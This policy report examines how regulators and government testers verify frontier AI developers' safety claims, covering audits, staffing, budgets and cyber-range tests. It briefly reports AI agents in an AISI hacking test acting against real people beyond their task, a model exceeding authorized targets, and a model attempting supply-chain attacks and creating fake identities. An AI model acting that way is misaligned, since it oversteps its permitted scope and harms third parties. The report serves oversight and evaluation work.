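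Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, with access to the model's written reasoning. This was a sensible use of the time, but if some of Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's assessment could be wrong too.

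For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so a regulator could not rely on it for that purpose.

Labels for different depths of checking would make such misunderstandings less likely. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 covers time-limited audits of particular systems, and AAL-4 means continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

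METR's October review would rank near the bottom of this scale at best, because Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to have deep access to non-public information, and METR had only one document. Its November work was much closer to what they describe. The levels would be useful to a regulator mainly as a warning about what an auditor could have missed. If Merrow announced that it had passed an audit at AAL-1, customers might notice only that it had passed, and not realize that an audit at that level could miss a determined fraud.

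### Six weeks and one disputed claim

Suppose a regulator has six weeks to decide whether to believe Merrow's claim that Merrow-3 is below its threshold for biological weapons. Merrow has reported that the model answered 96 of 200 questions correctly, or 48%, and the threshold is 65%. The regulator has two biologists and two engineers, and can demand documents and access to the model.

The regulator should start by asking for whatever may take time to arrive. On the first day, it asks Merrow to preserve the version it tested, prepare access to that version, and send the questions, answers, individual marks, code and a list of every run. While its engineers wait for access, they count the marks and compare the list of runs with Merrow's computing bills.

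A biologist can check the marking by reading ten randomly chosen failed answers, which takes under two hours at ten minutes each. Merrow's marking program failed 104 answers. For the true score to reach 65%, it must have wrongly failed at least 34 of them, and more if it also wrongly passed any. If 34 were wrong, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them more than 98% of the time. If the program marked all ten correctly, marking errors almost certainly don't explain why the model is below the threshold, and the team can move on.

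In the second week the biologists read the questions, and the whole team reads the memos and talks to Merrow's staff. The team learns that the model had one attempt per question and no web search. So the published number is probably accurate, and the dispute is about how hard Merrow tried to get the model's best performance.

The engineers should still rerun the original test in the third week, to check their own equipment. If they get 30% because Merrow's scaffold doesn't work properly on their computers, any later result would be meaningless. They should also put some questions through a customer account to see whether the answers seem to come from the same model. Getting the code to work may take most of the week, and the run itself perhaps a few hours.

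They spend the fourth and fifth weeks on the test that Merrow didn't run. The model gets the same questions, a search engine and ten attempts, then has to choose one final answer, because a novice couldn't tell which of the ten was right. The engineers use the helpful-only version if Merrow has one, and the biologists read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test or found the answers online. The sixth week is for Merrow's reply and the written decision.

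The team should proceed differently in other disputes. If an employee says that Merrow falsified its logs, the rerun should come first, because the audit would depend on those logs. If Merrow has deleted the tested version, the team can only audit the old result and test whatever version remains. If Merrow claims that its model never deceives users, the team should begin with transcripts of real use, which contain fewer signs to the model that it is being tested.

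If Merrow-3 gets 75% on the stronger test, Merrow's claim is false, even though its published score was correct. If the model gets 58%, the regulator can let the claim stand for now but should publish the number of attempts and the tools it allowed, so that anyone who finds a better method can show that the claim no longer holds.

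## Government testers with access by agreement

A regulator with legal powers could make Merrow hand over Merrow-3, but the two government bodies best known for testing frontier models would have to ask. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) get models because developers agree to share them, often before release and sometimes in versions without safeguards. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, and AISI had no legal way to insist on earlier access.

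### What developers hand over

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That could change. A minister told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that AISI already received recent models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

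The US center has written agreements with five developers. In the first two, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time or penalty for a developer that withholds a model.

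Cooperation can cover much more than the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitored for misuse. The US center tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws that let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A regulator that had to issue a formal decision before each step would struggle to work that quickly.

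AISI and the US center differ most in what they publish. AISI regularly reports results for named models. The US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had started asking why in August. One of the last assessments the center announced was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could test without the developer's permission.

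### The June executive order

The Next Web reported that on 21 May 2026 President Trump rejected a draft order that would have required developers to submit models 90 days before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them. The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is voluntary and expressly creates no licence or clearance requirement.

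Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so the order would allow a developer to offer only three. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

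Officials had still not published the detailed framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore cannot tell whether developers agreed to more than the order calls for.

| | AISI | US center | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Developers' consent | Agreements with five developers | Developers' consent |
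| Main subjects | Broad, including cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, biology, chemical weapons | Cybersecurity |
| Safeguards removed | In some tests | Frequently | Not specified in the order |
| Time before release | No legal minimum | No announced minimum | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Reports on named models | Had stopped by November 2026 | Classified benchmark |

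American developers may feel less free to refuse testing than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that needs the White House to approve its customers has a good reason to let the government test its model. But this pressure depends on the president's priorities, and unlike a legal duty, it gives testers no right they could enforce themselves.

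### Zero Energy, a test of OpenAI's models

AISI published its hardest hacking test so far on 1 December 2026. The test took place in a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a person or a model can attack safely. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts.

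The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI built it in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and used it to test three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have done. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

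GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve wins are good evidence of reliability on this network, because a model that won only three runs in four would win all 12 about 3% of the time. AISI's phrase "every completed run" is a reason to check how it treated any runs that crashed.

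The result is weaker evidence about real attacks, because no security team was watching the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why Astra did so much better, but it may make Zero Energy look easier to break into than AISI intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

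AISI's test neither confirmed nor contradicted OpenAI's main claims about Astra's safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than Sol. AISI could not check that because it tested the model with the safeguards disabled. OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its authorized target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Zero Energy measured whether a model could break into a network it had been told to attack, so a model could score high on it and still stay within its authorized targets elsewhere.

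AISI's test of ability went beyond OpenAI's own results by using a network that OpenAI had not designed. Its finding fits the large improvement over Sol described in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket.

Socket also found a problem with how OpenAI presented the 0% figure. The system card describes other independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities, but OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought the model better behaved than the full evidence suggests, although the findings came from different tests and do not prove that the 0% was wrong.

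### Why both bodies design their own tests

Merrow's regulator could rerun the company's virology test to check the 48%. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US center mostly don't do this kind of check. AISI describes its work as designing and running evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists tasks that include developing evaluation methods and assessing models for security risks, but not checking whether a developer reported its own score correctly.

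A government test has the advantage of putting every company's model through the same tasks. AISI has a set of 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On an expert-level set, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. With so few tasks, the gap between the first two is too small to rank them confidently, but the drop to the other two is more convincing. The companies' own system cards could not have supported this comparison, because companies choose different tasks and settings. AISI has also used shared tests to estimate that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

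Private tests are also harder for developers to train on, and a government can build them with knowledge that companies lack. The NSA, for example, presumably knows more than OpenAI about how hostile states attack networks.

AISI can also choose how much computing power to use when it tests a model. In July it warned that low-budget tests can understate cyber risk and that people should always interpret a result in light of its computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer that gave its model one attempt and $5 of computing power might honestly report a failure on a task that the model could complete with $50. Like any independent evaluation, though, AISI's tests seldom reveal whether a developer misreported its own score.

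Government testers can make mistakes too, so somebody needs to be able to check their work. AISI published the circumstances of Zero Energy, so outsiders can discount the result for the setup error. An error in the NSA's classified benchmark would be much harder to catch. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticized the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. She proposed that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluations. This would take time, but the delay seems worthwhile if it catches an error that could decide which models the government sees early.

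Political control is a related worry. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Outsiders would have trouble telling which side was right without published results.

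### How AISI lost access to new models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model.

Anthropic may have had little choice. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model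 "because they’re American companies".

Anthropic declined to comment on the request. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had said that only some American organizations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Bloomberg reported that, earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This episode does not justify inferring that Anthropic was hiding a bad test result.

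The White House reportedly reversed its request within three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's 11 October report that companies could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented. AISI had versions of OpenAI's models without safeguards for its December test, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating again. AISI said it expected to test other companies' frontier models.

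AISI might not have been able to test Mythos 5.1 fully in any case, because the model appeared while AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations were paused. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused the riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its work only around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

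This incident supports one of the developers' reasons for setting limits. A company that hands over a model without safeguards has to trust the tester to contain it. When OpenAI announced its plans for testing Astra, it promised to send outside testers recommended security controls for riskier evaluations. Such conditions are sensible, but a developer could use them to delay a test it disliked. A tester without legal powers would have to accept the delay or go without the model.

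Even when testers have access, disputes arise over how much time they get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess some models, while earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation helps with a set of 95 short tasks, but much less when biologists have to read answers or engineers have to build a new cyber range. A tester who runs out of time may report only that it found no serious problem.

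A legal power to demand access, such as the AI Office has, would prevent a developer from refusing outright, but it would not guarantee better tests. Merrow's engineers could comply with an order and still be slow to explain why a scaffold kept crashing. They would probably help more readily if they expected AISI to report a flaw privately and let them fix it. The best arrangement may be voluntary cooperation with a legal power in reserve, so that the developer gains little by withdrawing.

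### Sharing results with other governments and the AI Office

In 2024 the British and American institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes, promised to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Two years later, the White House nonetheless asked companies to withhold models from the British. In May 2026 AISI made a narrower agreement with its Australian counterpart, covering best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings.

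The EU's AI Office could use a published AISI test as a reason to ask a developer questions. Private results are harder to get, because the European Commission can send an Article 91 request only to a model's provider, not to a foreign government's institute. But the provider may have a copy. Suppose AISI gives a helpful-only version of Merrow-3 a search engine and ten attempts per question, finds that it scores 70% on AISI's own virology test, and sends Merrow a confidential report. The Commission could ask Merrow for the report if it needed the report to assess whether Merrow had evaluated its model properly. Promising AISI to keep the report confidential would probably not excuse Merrow from answering.

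The Commission would have more difficulty getting American results. If the US government had classified its findings, Merrow might break American law by handing them over. The US center is also unlikely to volunteer them, because NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its tasks.

If the Commission wanted to demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, the AI Office would have to run its own test, even if it had a detailed British report. Merrow could also argue that AISI tested a version with no safeguards, which no European customer can use, or that a setup error had spoiled the result. The Commission would need AISI's settings and logs to reply. If AISI supplied them along with its questions, the AI Office could repeat the test on Merrow-3 in weeks instead of designing a new one.

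If Merrow faced a European fine after cooperating with AISI, it might give the institute less time with Merrow-4 or not share the model at all. AISI could reduce that risk by telling developers in advance which findings it would pass on, and by sharing its methods with the AI Office more freely than its results on particular models.

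## Whether regulators have the staff and skills to check

A set of British test questions would help the AI Office only if it had staff who could run the test and interpret the answers. Outsiders rarely examine how well a regulator does such work. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced its law on hiring software and concluded that the enforcement was "ineffective".

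### New York City's review of 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or evaluates employees for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such software in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the software picked 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women would be 0.75. A regulator can easily check much of this with a list of the requirements and simple arithmetic.

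The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the audits that 32 companies had published and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Their firm sells help with bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

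The Comptroller did not prove that all 17 were violations, but even if only six were, the city had missed at least five. Both teams had the same documents, so lack of access doesn't explain the difference. When the department judged possible violations, it did not use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

The department also relied mostly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

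A review of published audits also couldn't catch employers that had published nothing. *Null Compliance* found audits on the websites of only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Some of the others may not have used such software, or may have judged that it influenced their decisions too little for the law to apply.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why it got so few complaints, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

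An evaluation of a frontier model is much harder to check than an impact ratio. The AI Office has specialists whom the city department lacked, but it could still make the same mistake. Merrow's Model Report would look complete to a lawyer there who found every required heading and a score of 48% against a threshold of 65%. A biologist might notice that the marking program had scored a correct answer as wrong, but only if someone asked her to read the samples.

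### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The other 73 were in units with other tasks, such as promoting innovation and robotics.

Before the office's enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen had given a slightly higher figure for the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few people may have left since, or the Commission may have counted differently. "Most" could mean as few as 21, and she did not say in her answer how many could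 judge a biology test.

The office filled its senior technical posts late. The safety unit had no head for its first 18 months, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office also had no lead scientific adviser at that point, but by the time enforcement began in August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who studies how to verify and control AI systems (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

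The office may gain more staff, but news reports differ on whether the expansion has begun. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion by 38 people as already under way. A day earlier, Soares wrote that the Commission had proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific and probably correct, so those posts should not count towards the office's present capacity. (The number of people already working on AI safety is also 38, apparently by coincidence.) *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan to hire 53 people, partly to centralize enforcement.

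### Budgets and computing power

The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had at its launch. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites these figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and reports that at least two people left the office for AISI in 2025. Losing even two people would hurt the office if both knew how to test a frontier model.

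In 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing systemic risks. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission divided the work into six lots, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The average of €1.5 million per lot would pay for a small team for a few years or a large set of new tests, but probably not both.

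The Commission's August announcement gives no figure for the office's computing power. This may not matter much, because the most common tests are cheap to run. If the office asked Merrow-3 for 10,000 answers at an assumed 50 cents each, it would pay about €5,000. AISI's fastest successful run on its hardest hacking test used about $50 of computing power. The office would need powerful machines of its own mainly to test open-weight models or to examine a model without the developer's help, because it can run other white-box tests on the developer's computers.

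### How much work one release takes

The six-week check of Merrow's biological claim in an earlier example occupied two biologists and two engineers. Adding a full-time lawyer brings the work to 30 person-weeks. But a developer makes claims about several risks when it releases a model. Suppose there are four: weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. Suppose also that:

- two people need two weeks to read the documents on each claim;
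- every in-depth check takes 30 person-weeks, like the biological one;
- six developers each release four models a year, which makes 24 releases and 96 claims;
- a full-time employee works 44 weeks a year, and half of that time goes to meetings, incidents, complaints and other duties.

| What the office does for every release | Person-weeks per release | Person-weeks per year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
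| Reads the documents on all four claims | 16 | 384 | 18 |
| Also checks one claim in depth | 46 | 1,104 | 50 |
| Also checks all four claims in depth | 136 | 3,264 | 148 |

The office's 38 safety staff could therefore read the documents for every release and check about 15 of the 96 claims in depth. If they chose those claims at random, each release would have about an even chance of having at least one claim checked in depth. That could deter a developer from hiding a bad result, because it would not know which claims the office would pick.

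These numbers are rough. A second check of the same developer would probably take less time, because the engineers would already know its software. But building a new cyber range could take far longer than six weeks, and the office would need twice as many people if each developer released eight models a year. Anthropic published system cards for two models in September 2026 alone.

The total also doesn't show which skills the office needs. Checking all 24 weapons claims in depth would take 288 weeks of biologists' time, which would require about 13 biologists if they too spent half their time on other duties. A unit whose technical staff came mostly from cybersecurity might have enough people overall and still be unable to check Merrow's virology test.

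### Pour Demain's estimate and the open letter

Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, but Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached that number. The 148 in the table is close to 160 but only weakly supports it, since different assumptions could easily halve or double the 148.

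Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. The closest equivalent is the 72 people in the office's safety and compliance units, rather than its full staff of 145, and the compliance unit has other work too. To meet the recommendation, the office would have to more than double its supervisory staff.

Checking every important claim in depth might well take an office of 160 people. But an office can make lying risky without checking every claim, just as a tax authority doesn't audit every return. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That focus seems sensible for now, provided the office also checks some developers it has no reason to suspect.

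Pour Demain was also behind the November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, with The Future Society and CeSIA. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims including evaluation results and the use of computing power. The letter and the estimate of 160 share an author, so they are not independent assessments of the office.

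Checking a claim about computing power would take skills that biologists lack and that even experienced evaluators might not have. If a developer said it had trained a model just below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the office would need people who could compare that claim with records of how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently.

### The UK, the US and the three states

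AISI is probably better prepared than the AI Office to test models, partly because it began with more money. Transformer reports that the British government also freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI has since built its own cyber ranges and tested several developers' models on them, while the AI Office has not yet announced a test of any model.

Even AISI buys some of its expertise. In October 2024 it awarded a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for evaluations by outsiders, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a British government database. AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could use. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records that 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for another contract, which AISI awarded to Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025. The number of bids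 suggests that a government willing to pay can find people who want to do the work, though it does not show how many bidders could have done it well.

The US center can borrow experts from other agencies, but it may have fewer experienced leaders if three of its senior officials move to the White House as planned.

California, New York and Illinois need fewer testers because none of their frontier laws lets a state agency test a model, but they still need people who can tell whether a document is misleading. The first full-time employee of New York's DIGIT office is a technology lawyer. If six large developers each sent DIGIT a summary every three months, he could read all 24 summaries each year, but he would have no test records to compare them with. The attorneys general of California and New York are also building specialist AI units.

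New York City's experience is a warning for Illinois, which also relies on auditors hired by the companies, but for far more complicated tests. Companies could satisfy the law by filing a poor audit unless someone in the Attorney General's office can recognize it as poor.

### Who is qualified to test a frontier model

More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's first workshop for evaluators, in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The office selected 20 for its July 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, partly based on their experience of testing general-purpose models and their systemic risks, so the lower number does not mean that the supply of evaluators had shrunk. Neither number measures how many teams could run Merrow-3 with ten attempts and a search engine and recognise a correct virology answer. Christoph judges qualified independent evaluators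 to be even scarcer than the office's own staff.

The scoring system discussed in July covers skill and independence. Evaluators should know the subject of the test and how to evaluate a model, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission says participants broadly liked the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested changes to how the office would score financial and managerial independence.

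The office would do better to set minimum scores for independence and for skill, and choose among the teams that meet both, than to add the two scores together. Suppose one company has tested models for five developers, including Merrow, which supplies half its income, and a university laboratory has no ties to any developer but has never tested an AI agent. Their totals might be equal, although neither should test Merrow-3 alone.

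Evaluators can also check one another's work. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that participants at an AI Office workshop that spring had reviewed outside evaluations of models. Such reviews require few resources and could expose a badly designed test before the office relied on it. But if a few teams keep reviewing each other's work, they may come to miss the same problems.

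The office will have to compete with developers for these evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are also expected to use external evaluators, and the first Illinois audits will add to the demand. Developers can offer computing power, early access to models and higher pay. The office will find it harder to treat evaluators as independent the more often they accept these offers.

### Levies, contractors, secondments and shared tests

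A larger regulator would cost little for the companies it supervises. If 160 staff cost €150,000 each per year, including overheads, the total would be €24 million, or €4 million for each of six developers. New York already funds DIGIT through a levy on large developers. A levy creates less dependence on the companies than the Illinois audits do, because the regulator decides how to spend the money and a company cannot switch to another regulator. The dependence grows if one company pays most of the levy, since the regulator might then hesitate to drive that company out of the market. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by fixing the regulator's budget for several years and covering any shortfall from general taxation.

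Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff. At an assumed €1,500 a day, the Commission's €9 million would buy 1,200 person-weeks, enough for 40 in-depth checks if none of it went on designing new tests. But someone at the office has to decide what the contractor tests and notice if the work is poor. A contractor that hopes to work for Merrow next year may also be reluctant to embarrass it. The office should therefore keep enough specialists of its own to repeat part of a contractor's test.

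Regulators could also borrow staff. An engineer on secondment from Merrow would know where a developer is likely to keep its discarded runs, which could save a regulator weeks. But she would expect to return to Merrow, and its competitors would object to her seeing their secrets. So she should not work on a case about any developer, though she could safely teach the regulator's staff how test software works. Universities and public agencies are safer sources of help. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández.

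The scientific panel's 60 experts could also help with testing, but most have other jobs. If each could spare 20 days a year, they would provide 240 person-weeks, enough for eight in-depth checks. Their subject knowledge would probably help the office more than the extra hours. For example, a virologist on the panel might need only an afternoon to see that Merrow's questions tested textbook recall.

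Sharing tests would save each government from designing its own. Christoph notes that an international network whose members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea is working on common evaluation methods and documentation. The AI Security Institute has published guidance agreed between institutes on how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, report settings and get a model to show its full ability. If two governments follow the same guidance, each can use the other's results with more confidence.

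But a mistake in a shared test, such as a setup error like the one in Zero Energy, affects everyone who uses it. Regulators would also still depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer that withheld a model from AISI would delay any regulator waiting for AISI's results. Governments would do better to share the questions and software, and let a regulator with legal powers run some of the tests itself.

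### How ready the Commission says it is

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office had established "the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers" and had spent the previous year in technical dialogues with providers about their risk assessments.

The office had filled its senior technical posts by August 2026 and sent its first formal requests within three weeks. A year of dialogues should also have taught its staff how developers test their models. This is good evidence that the office can ask informed questions, but weaker evidence that it can test a model. The Commission has proposed 38 more people to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which suggests that it does not think the present staff can do all of the office's work.

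The New York Comptroller's method could measure a regulator's ability to check evaluations better than staff numbers do. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how EU bodies use public money, could take a random sample of Model Reports that the AI Office had accepted, have independent specialists review the same material, and count the problems the office had missed. The specialists would need access to confidential reports, and some would have to be biologists.
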